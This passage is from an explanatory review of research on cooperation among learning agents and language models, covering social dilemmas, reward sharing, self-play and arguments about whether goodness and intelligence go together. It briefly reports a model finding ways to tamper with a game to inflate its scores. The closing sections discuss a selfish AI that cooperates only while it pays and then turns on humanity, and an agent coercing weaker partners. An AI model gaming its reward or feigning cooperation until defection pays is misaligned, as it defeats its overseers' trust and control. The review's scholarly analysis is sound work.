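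Gallego argues that the social measures helped in Cleanup because a low reward can mean either too few cleaners or too many, and a model can't tell which from the reward alone. Apples run out early if too few agents clean, while if too many do, the cleaners give up a lot of reward and equality drops. A model given the social measures wrote a program that sent more agents to the river as pollution rose, whereas without them it wrote one in which only four of the ten agents could ever clean. In Gathering, the reward was informative enough by itself, but one program written from reward alone still had agents chase and shoot each other, while one written with the social measures divided the map into territories and had agents never fire.

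The social measures therefore helped the model diagnose problems without changing the objective in the prompt. Similarly, the guilt penalty in the 2018 experiments may have helped partly by making learning easier. The size of the gain is uncertain because each average comes from three runs, and Gemini's results in Cleanup ranged from 116 to 257 points with reward alone and from 144 to 349 with the extra measures. Gallego found no sign that the programs cheated by tampering with the game. But when asked to look for ways to do so, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, found several, which could raise the social measures along with the reward.

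### Reasoning models as free riders

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. If that makes it better at identifying the strategy that scores highest for it, it could cooperate less in a one-shot game, where defecting gives the higher score, and more in a repeated one.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers. In a one-shot public goods game, each of four players could keep its points or contribute them. The game doubled contributions and divided them equally among the four players, so a contributor got back only half of its own contribution. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

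| Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93 |

The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through the decision in steps. With 15 steps, its contributions fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest, so the wording of the steps may have made it more likely to keep its points.

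When groups of four played ten rounds, groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, and GPT-4o then cooperated less as the rounds went on. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less. As in the human Cleanup data, less cooperative players earned more than others in their group, but less cooperative groups earned less than other groups.

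Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a game with punishment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between two institutions, one of which let members reward and punish each other. It then contributed up to 20 tokens to its institution's project. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them among the members. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

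| Model | Type | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The four ordinary models in the study contributed more than the five reasoning models and mostly earned more. Free-riding explains only part of the difference in earnings. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total, so without punishment an agent should earn an average of 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. This formula gives 48.2 for GPT-4o, which used no punishment and earned almost exactly that amount. For o3-mini at high effort, the formula gives 47.5, but the model earned about 10 less.

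The o3-mini agents' low payoffs likely came more from punishment than from a refusal to contribute. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, but a punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, so the group loses four. The o3-mini agents punished nearly as often as they rewarded. However, the high-effort version had only one run, while most other models had five.

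### When cooperating pays

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Among newer models, the contrast between reasoning and ordinary models largely disappears. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning on four one-shot dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. The newer models, reasoning or not, defected almost every time. But they were instructed to maximize their own points, which in these games means defecting, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave without such instructions.

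GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and earned the least. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, it averaged −0.13, while the other models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users switch to models that earn more. GPT-4o disappeared from the population, and the average payoff fell because the remaining models could no longer exploit it.

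The researchers also changed the games so that cooperation could serve a selfish player:

- Under repetition, the same players met again after each round with probability 0.8 and could see the last three rounds.
- With a mediator, players could hand over their decision to a program whose rules they all knew. It might, for example, cooperate only if everyone had handed over their decision.
- With contracts, players could agree in advance on payments for particular actions.

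The table shows average payoffs on the same scale. The first two columns of figures assume that all six models are equally common.

| Version of the games | All models | GPT-4o | All models after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Selection eliminated cooperation in the one-shot games and made it almost universal in the other three versions. GPT-4o earned the least in all four, but for different reasons. It cooperated in the one-shot games when defecting would have earned it more, and it often failed to hand over its decision to the mediator when doing so would have helped it, sometimes choosing at random to stay unpredictable. The models that defected most reliably in the one-shot games readily cooperated when it benefited them.

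Reasoning made little difference to earnings in Gemini 3 Flash, the only model that the researchers tested both with and without it. With a mediator, the model averaged 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without. With contracts, it averaged 1.06 with reasoning and 1.14 without. An agent can score above 1 with contracts because other agents may pay it.

Reputation was much less effective. When partners changed every round and agents could see a partner's recent games, the average payoff was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when agents could also see how that partner's previous partners had behaved.

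### Cooperation out of habit

Cooperating more doesn't always help the group either. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool ends up below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. When p is below one half, the group does best on average if nobody contributes. When p is above one half, it does best if contributions total exactly 120, an average of 20 per player.

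Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, where giving destroys units and helps nobody, so concern for others can't explain those contributions. When told that only its own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its contribution at zero risk from 18 units to 0.3, while Grok 4.20 still contributed about 37.

Across all risk levels, groups of Grok 4.20 earned an average of 5 units per player, compared with 20 for groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which split the target exactly. Grok was the most generous model, but its groups earned the least because it kept contributing after the target had been met.

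Within a group, whoever contributes less earns more on average unless a catastrophe is certain, since everyone shares the same pool and the same risk. But an agent can earn more than the rest of its group and still earn less than it would have by contributing more. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group met its target in only 11 of 30 games, although groups of six Gemini agents never missed. If p is 0.9 and the group falls short by those 2 units, the Qwen agent has an expected payoff of 2.2, slightly above the others' 2.0, but it would have kept 20 by contributing in the last round as well.

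Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to simulate a population whose members imitate higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, selection favored Qwen. At p = 0.9, the resulting groups met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups with a randomly chosen model. When 30 agents mixed at random in groups of six, selection favored Gemini at moderate and high risk. With more than one group, an agent that causes its own group to fail earns less than agents in groups that succeed.

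### Two dispositions in the same model

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked each of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) for collective-minded strategies and selfish ones, then had the same model turn each strategy into code. The collective-minded strategies cooperated more in all three games. A group's total payoff generally fell as its share of selfish strategies grew, but in a game that needed only half the players to contribute, groups did best when half their strategies were selfish.

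The researchers then simulated 512 users who copied the model and disposition of higher earners. The table shows the final share of collective-minded agents and the group's total payoff, where 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% the highest.

| Game | Collective, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Collective, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
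| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that collective-minded agents survive better in small groups because some of those groups happen to contain only collective-minded agents and do very well. If half the population is collective-minded, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being all collective-minded, while for a group of 64 the chance is practically zero.

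Cooperating also lowers an agent's own payoff more in larger groups. In their public goods game, a cooperator contributes 1 point, which the game doubles and divides among everyone. In a group of four, the cooperator gets back 0.5 of its contribution and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back only 0.03 and loses 0.97. A collective-minded agent therefore loses nearly twice as much of its contribution in the larger group, and selection acts on that loss even if every group has the same mix of dispositions.

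## Team games and self-play: how reward sharing affects skill

Team games test skill more directly than social dilemmas do, because a team's results depend on how well it plays against other teams. Researchers can also vary how much reward teammates share.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, OpenAI Five. This system learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Copies of a single neural network controlled its five heroes. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

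A game lasts about 20,000 steps, so winning is too rare an event to learn from efficiently. OpenAI therefore also rewarded smaller achievements. Some rewards went to the whole team, such as those for destroying enemy buildings, while others went only to the hero responsible, such as those for collecting gold. A setting called team spirit, τ, then mixed each hero's reward with the team's average:

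final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

The table shows what happens to 1 point a single hero earns. The last column is a rough calculation of how much teammates' rewards add to the variance in a hero's learning signal, assuming all five heroes' rewards vary independently and by the same amount.

| Team spirit | The earner gets | Each teammate gets | Variance added by teammates |
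|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 400% |

OpenAI ultimately wanted heroes to act for the good of the team, which corresponds to a team spirit of 1. But Berner and colleagues found that lower values reduced the noise early in training, when heroes were still learning to move and fight. They raised team spirit to 1 over the original ten-month run. In a second run, called Rerun, they used 0.3 for the first 13 days and then moved gradually to 0.8. They had planned to reach 1, but Rerun matched the original system's skill first.

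Berner and colleagues also compared different values of team spirit directly, though only in early training. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based on results against other agents, in which a simple hand-coded program scores 100. Agents with a team spirit of 0 were the fastest to reach ratings below 125, but those with 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. The researchers expected 1 to be best later on, but didn't test this. Rerun already had a rating of 210, well above the range compared, when they raised its team spirit to 0.8. The evidence therefore supports starting with little sharing and increasing it later, but it doesn't show whether full sharing is ever best.

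Sharing may sometimes make learning steadier. In Dota 2, a powerful item called Divine Rapier drops when its owner dies, and any player can pick it up. Rerun's agents got worse once they began using it. The original agents did not, and Berner and colleagues suspect this was because OpenAI had introduced the item only after raising team spirit to 1. With full sharing, a hero's reward doesn't depend on which teammate holds the item.

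OpenAI Five shows that agents can become extremely skilled while sharing reward with teammates, but its agents were prosocial only towards their own team. OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so with a team spirit of 1, an opponent's point lowered a hero's reward by as much as a teammate's point raised it. The agents also practised constantly against opponents, unlike Melting Pot's reward-sharing agents, many of which had trained only with cooperators.

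### When some self-interest helps the group

In Dota 2, OpenAI changed the amount of reward sharing as training went on. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, instead kept it fixed during training and compared many mixtures. Each agent had three weights adding up to 1, for its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole group's average reward. The researchers call these weights the agent's credo.

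Six agents played Cleanup in three teams of two. The researchers trained groups eight times with each of 21 credos, giving all six agents the same credo. The credo weights only redistribute the group's points, so average rewards are comparable across credos. Purely selfish groups earned the least, but groups with fully shared reward were far from the best.

| Weight on self | Weight on team | Weight on everyone | Average reward per agent | Typical division of labor |
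|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than 2 full-time cleaners |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |

Under full sharing, too many agents cleaned. In a typical run, two pickers collected over 700 apples each, and the four cleaners received an equal share of the reward. A cleaner could have raised the group's total, and therefore its own training reward, by switching to picking, but the agents did not learn to switch. This resembles the lazy agent problem, except that these agents were working hard at a job that already had enough workers.

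Putting a weight of 0.2 on an agent's own reward doubled the value of an apple to the agent that picked it, from 0.17 to 0.33, while every other agent still received 0.13. This led two more agents to pick apples, and the four pickers collected about 600 each. The cleaners still had a reason to clean because they received part of the reward for every apple. With these weights, an agent values another agent's point at 0.4 of its own, close to the ratio of 0.5 that worked best in the Cleanup experiments by Guo and colleagues.

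Agents that cared mainly about their own team also did well, and a little self-interest helped the group. Two of the teams usually split into one cleaner and one picker, so the river had two cleaners. Free-riding returned when the weight on self rose to 0.4. Only one team then fully split its roles, and a member of another team kept leaving the river to pick apples.

Radke and colleagues suggest that full sharing fails because credit assignment gets harder as more agents share a reward. They did not test this separately, but it fits their results in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents only had to choose whether to cooperate and had no roles to divide. Agents that fully shared rewards learned to cooperate with everyone, which gives the highest possible total reward. Purely selfish agents quickly learned to defect. Agents that cared only about their team learned to cooperate with teammates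 and, in some versions of the game, with most outsiders too.

If the problem is credit assignment, there may be remedies other than selfishness. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns a score for the whole team and then gives each agent credit for its part in that score. An agent can then get a clear signal without changing the team's goal. The best amount of reward sharing therefore depends on the task, how much the agents have already learned, and how well the learning method identifies each agent's contribution.

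### Full sharing with agents that already have skills

A recent experiment with language models suggests that full reward sharing can work when agents start out competent. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), Zarov, Course and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small organization. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists, which communicate through message boards and shared files. Every agent trains on the organization's total reward, with no estimate of what each contributed.

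Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of team runs in which specialists planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from about 10% to nearly 60%. OpenAI Five's heroes shared one network too, but they learned faster at first with little reward sharing. A likely reason for the difference is that the language model could already write, code and search before this training began, so its agents didn't have to learn basic skills from a noisy team reward.

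Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with separate rewards, so they can't show that sharing was better than selfishness. They did compare the trained organization with the same model working alone. On benchmarks scored in percent, organizations of up to eight specialists scored 3.6 points higher on average. A single agent required to write as much text as the organization recovered about four-fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the organization was ahead. Eight agents working separately, with a ninth step to pick the best answer, came within a point of the organization on average. Most of the improvement from teamwork therefore came from more computation. The organization's clearest advantage was speed, since it took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount.

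Training on a shared reward also did not reliably make the model more cooperative in games it had not trained on, which Zarov and colleagues tested at several points in training. In a Stag Hunt for eight players that required six hunters, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. Agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff in their reasoning, which did not become more openly selfish. In a public goods game without punishment, average contributions rose to 81% of what players had, fell to 31%, and ended near 50%, about where they had started. But agents became much less likely to spend resources on harming a rival group.

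### Learning to reason by playing against oneself

Besides sharing rewards, another way to use other agents in training is self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skills learned this way carry over to tasks unrelated to games. It trained language models on three zero-sum games, with one model playing both sides: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a simple form of poker) and a trading game.

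The researchers then measured average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions, improved from 34.0 to 44.5, and a larger base model in the same family improved from 39.5 to 49.6. Models that had already received more training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason improved by 1.4.

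Liu and colleagues included several controls:

- Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised Qwen3-4B-Base to only 39.7, so self-play added something that these examples did not.
- Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model's performance collapse.
- Training against a fixed language model helped less than self-play. Against one version of Google's Gemini, the trained model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, which suggests that it was learning that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the win rate stayed near 50% because the opponent kept improving.

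The model also reasoned in similar ways in the games and in mathematics. Late in training, for example, it worked case by case in 72% of game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. This fits the idea that the model was transferring a way of thinking, but it doesn't prove that the pattern caused the higher scores.

### How much competition contributes

Larger experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from practice in explicit reasoning, with or without a rival. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, used a language model to invent 26 zero-sum games, which they added to the three from SPIRAL. They first trained models to imitate a larger model's reasoning as it played against itself, then trained them further through self-play. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 benchmarks. All the imitation runs used the same teacher and the same amount of text.

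| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating moves, with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| Imitating reasoning in the three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Imitating reasoning on problems outside games | 60.8 |
| Imitating reasoning in the larger set of games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Of the 19.4 points this model gained, 17.0 came from imitation and 2.4 from the self-play that followed. Across the four models tested, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Ordinary reasoning problems worked about as well as the original three games, and for Mistral-Nemo they worked 5.8 points better than the larger set of games. The drop to 28.8 shows that learning which moves to make did not help by itself. Some of the large gain in SPIRAL may therefore have come from a base model learning to reason at length, which other kinds of training can also teach.

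Training on a wider variety of games also helped. Li and colleagues held the amount of imitation data constant and found that the average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. *Stratagem* (2026), a follow-up to SPIRAL, found that training on several games gave the best score on six of nine benchmarks, compared with training on one game at a time.

These results show that competitive training can improve general skills, but they do not show that selfish agents learn better than prosocial ones. The players' rewards always cancel out, as in Melting Pot's zero-sum games, so there is no shared reward to train on. Comparing selfish and prosocial agents requires games in which players can also gain together.

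### Competitive and cooperative games on the same tests

Cooperative self-play can teach a model to play a game well. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) used one negotiation game and changed only the objective, making it fully cooperative, strictly competitive or a mixture. When both players could gain, self-play raised the models' scores to between 14 and 17 times their original level. The trained models also scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as the original models when cooperating or competing with people, though still in the same game.

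Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, compared how well skills from competitive and cooperative games carried over to other tasks. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on one game each. The games were Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker, and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and share a single score. They trained a fourth copy on all three games. All the models then took the same seven tests of mathematics and knowledge alone, in a debate between opposing agents, and in AutoGen, a system in which agents work together. The table shows the average scores.

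| Training | Alone | Debate | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe (competitive) | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn Poker (competitive) | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Mini Hanabi (cooperative) | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| SPIRAL (three competitive games) | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |

Every kind of game training helped models debate, work together and take tests alone. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare models for debate and cooperative games prepare them for working together. The debate scores support the first claim, but the model trained on poker, a competitive game, did just as well at working together as the model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative one. When models took the tests alone, the Hanabi model scored between the two models trained on competitive games.

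The differences are also small. One more correct answer on AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, raises a model's average by about half a point. The games also differ in more than their rewards, since Hanabi depends on hidden information and hints, while in Tic-Tac-Toe both players see everything. The results therefore don't show which kind of reward builds more general skill, though training on both kinds of game gave the best results whenever agents worked with others.

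Skills also transferred between competitive and cooperative games. The model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe through self-play scored 50.5 on Mini Hanabi, not far below the Hanabi specialist's 55.6. Training against a fixed expert opponent instead made the model better at Tic-Tac-Toe, but it scored only 34.9 on Mini Hanabi. As in SPIRAL, an opponent that improved along with the model led to broader learning.

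Other experiments have found little or no transfer to academic tests. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) also trained Qwen3-4B on Hanabi. The model improved by more than 10% at another cooperative game, a group number-guessing game, but its score on a later year's AIME hardly changed. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained a model on six games, including Diplomacy and Avalon, which mix alliances with rivalry. The model's scores fell slightly, by 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 1.8 on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers ran these tests to check that game training had not damaged the model's general abilities, which the training was not designed to improve.

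The most direct comparison of competitive and cooperative rewards uses mathematics problems instead of games. In *Agon* (2026), two different models train together and read each other's draft solutions. In the competitive version, a model earns a reward for a correct answer and a bonus for outperforming its rival. When all models generated the same amount of text, competing models solved more hard problems than models that cooperated, revised their own drafts, or trained in the ordinary way, and the smallest models gained the most.

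This method depended on models reading a rival's work, because competition alone would have had no effect under the learning algorithm used. The models also never had to choose between their own reward and a correct solution, so their competition had little in common with the selfishness that empties the orchard in Cleanup.

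## The argument from these results to the capability of a single agent

Someone who believes that goodness and intelligence support each other could use these experiments to argue that a moral agent would become more capable than an immoral one. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Agents that care about each other's returns earn more together than selfish agents do.
2. Agents that earn more have more resources, attract more partners and get more chances to learn.
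3. These advantages compound into capability, because a more capable agent can earn, attract and learn still more.
4. A moral agent cares about others in the way that produces these advantages, and an immoral agent does not.
5. A moral agent could therefore outgrow an immoral one that began with the same abilities.

The training runs with whole groups support the first step well, at least in games where individual and group interests conflict. The later steps go beyond what the experiments measured.

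### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

The best-known case against a link between goodness and intelligence is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent agent could therefore care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a mind that could modify itself and strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

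The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which grow fastest. An agent that cares only about pi could be possible and still usually lose to cooperative rivals, so one can accept both the thesis and the argument above. The thesis does rule out a simpler argument, that an agent can't become highly intelligent without also becoming good.

Some philosophers have defended views close to that simpler argument. Müller and Cannon argued that people can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, so a far more intelligent system should be able to do the same. Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the standard argument for AI as an existential threat survives this objection. Railton suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If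 so, removing an agent's moral sensitivity could damage its other abilities. Railton cited the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence, but did not claim that every superintelligence would be moral.

Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips might write excellent ethics papers and be fully able to reconsider its goal. But it would normally have no reason to change that goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

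Dung also considers moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it. If moral truths exist and a superintelligence could discover them, internalism seems to imply that it would be motivated to act on them. Dung replies that internalism only restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine declares killing wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist will say that it never really made the judgment, so internalism doesn't rule out such a machine.

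According to Dung, a critic of the orthogonality thesis has to show that an agent needs particular goals to learn particular abilities. Reinforcement learning gives some reason to doubt that it does, since designers choose the reward separately from the learning method. A system can become very good at collecting a worthless reward, for instance by circling forever in a video game. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could teach the full range of complex real-world skills, and notes that learning fails if rewards are too rare.

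Cleanup may be a small example of that last problem, since Melting Pot's selfish agents had no apples to practice on. But they could have had that practice with the same goal if they had trained alongside cleaners.

### Petersen's route from intelligence to ethics

Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) gives a more detailed argument for a link. It begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even "maximize paperclips" doesn't settle whether a clip 20 nanometers long counts, or one that will never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper. Designers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

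To learn a goal, the machine needs some standard for judging its guesses. If that standard were a deeper goal, it would be the machine's real final goal, and the same problem would arise for that goal. Petersen therefore proposes that the machine seek coherence by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together.

A coherent planner has to take its future selves into account, or they will undo its plans. But a program can copy and split itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. Nor is there one between its earlier goals and its designers' goals, or between its designers' goals and other people's. The program would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

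The last part of this argument is the hardest to accept, because an agent could agree that the boundaries between agents are blurred and still give more weight to its own copies than to strangers. Petersen acknowledged the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a tyrant who wanted to maximize suffering could be perfectly coherent. Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and exempted machines whose goals are simple enough to specify in advance.

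The agents in Cleanup and Harvest have goals of that simple kind, since an apple is worth exactly 1 point, so their behavior can't confirm or refute Petersen's argument. His argument also reverses the one at the start of this section. If Petersen is right, intelligence makes agents ethical, so an immoral agent could grow just as fast as a moral one and become moral along the way.

### Does a higher return make an agent more capable?

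In these experiments, agents that earn a high return don't get a larger network, faster hardware or more training as a result. This keeps the comparison fair, but it means success can't compound by making an agent more capable.

Outside a game, an agent might spend its earnings on computing power or data. Suppose that agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and that every point an agent earns in a round makes it 1% more capable. For simplicity, the payoffs stay the same as the agents become more capable. The table shows how much more capable each agent is after 20 rounds.

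| Agent | Points per round | Growth after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator paired with a cooperator | 3 | 81% |
| Defector paired with a defector | 1 | 22% |
| Defector paired with a cooperator | 4 | 119% |
| Cooperator paired with a defector | 0 | 0% |

Compounding therefore helps whoever is already ahead. Cooperators outgrow defectors if they mostly meet each other, but a defector that keeps finding cooperators outgrows everyone. In the selection experiments, too, cooperation spread only where cooperators met often enough or the rules made cooperation advantageous.

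It is also uncertain whether a prosocial agent gets better chances to learn. Melting Pot's prosocial agents had little practice with partners that defected. Neither competitive nor cooperative games were clearly better at improving language models' general skills.

### An agent that needs no partners

An agent gains from cooperating only if its partner offers something the agent can't get more easily another way. Suppose two agents make 12 points per round by working together and split them equally. Alone, the weaker agent makes 2. The table shows what the stronger agent gains from sharing, compared with its best alternative.

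| What the stronger agent can do | It earns by sharing | Best alternative | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 2 points alone | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Make 6 points alone | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Make all 12 points alone | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| Force its partner to work for nothing, at a cost of 1 | 6 | 11 | −5 |
| Force its partner to work for nothing, at a cost of 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The stronger agent doesn't have to accept an equal split. The weaker agent is better off with anything above 2 points, so both can benefit from a deal as long as the stronger one makes less than 10 alone. A weaker partner can also help by doing simple jobs, which frees the stronger agent for harder ones. Cooperation can therefore survive a large difference in ability, though the weaker agent gets worse terms, the same ones a purely selfish agent would offer.

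Repeat contact matters less as an agent becomes more self-sufficient. Suppose the stronger agent could take all 12 points once, after which its partner would leave and it would work alone. If there is a chance δ of another round each time, and the agent makes s points alone, sharing pays only if

δ ≥ 6 / (12 − s)

An agent that makes 2 points alone should keep splitting equally if the chance of another round is at least 60%. For an agent that makes 5 points alone, the chance must be at least 86%. Once an agent can make 6 or more points alone, an equal split isn't worthwhile, however likely another round is.

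Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, is optimistic that competition among many AI systems could produce cooperative values, as it did in human evolution. But Millidge expects this only under conditions that include roughly equal power, interactions that can benefit both sides, and agents that remember how others behaved. If one agent has no rivals, nothing restrains it.

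Millidge also points out that being more powerful than any other single agent is very different from being more powerful than all of them together. In the example, coercion at a cost of 1 leaves the stronger agent with 11 points. If each bystander that helps the victim adds 2 points to that cost, three bystanders leave the stronger agent with 5, and sharing becomes the better choice. In the partner-choice experiments, cooperators likewise did well when enough other agents were willing to punish defectors.

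Most of the games in these experiments guarantee that agents need each other. In Cleanup, collecting apples doesn't make an agent faster or stronger, so no agent can become capable of running the whole orchard alone. This is a serious problem for an argument about one agent outgrowing the rest, because an agent that did so would no longer be in the conditions that made cooperation beneficial.

### Cooperating as a means

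A selfish agent can also cooperate for as long as cooperation benefits it. Learning-aware agents cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and so did recent language models told to maximize their own points. Bostrom warns that such cooperation may end suddenly. An agent that wants only to compute digits of pi might act morally while this helps it, then turn on humanity as soon as it expects to get more digits that way.

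A moral agent should behave differently in that situation, but a prosocial training reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will. If the agent that can give up 1 point to force its partner to work weights both payoffs equally (α = 0.5), sharing is worth 6 to it, the average of 6 and 6, while coercion is worth 5.5, the average of 11 and 0. It prefers to share only because coercion loses a point. Without that loss, both outcomes would be worth 6, and the agent would be indifferent between sharing and taking everything.

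A reward that included fairness would solve this problem. But moral values also usually include some concern for outsiders and limits on how anyone may be treated. OpenAI Five's heroes came to share their rewards fully with teammates, but their reward also rose when their opponents' reward fell. Reward sharing can therefore produce cooperation within a team without producing anything resembling moral values.

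*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* defends the idea that superintelligence would be benevolent, but says that experiments would change its author's mind if they showed more intelligent systems defecting more rather than cooperating more. The evidence so far is mixed. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Some early reasoning models were less generous than ordinary ones, but newer models cooperated when doing so benefited them. Skill seems to help agents find whatever their situation rewards, which may be cooperation or defection.

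### When good and bad agents compete

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, asks whether agents with good values would lose a long competition for power. One reason to think they wouldn't is the strategy-stealing assumption that good agents can copy whatever works for their rivals. For example, an agent that wants happiness could gather resources the same way as one that wants paperclips, and differ only in how it finally used them.

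The same reasoning applies in reverse, because a selfish agent can copy the strategies of a cooperative one. If copying were perfect and took no resources for either, neither would outgrow the other. A cooperative agent can win only if it has some advantage that a selfish agent can't copy, or can copy only by using more resources.

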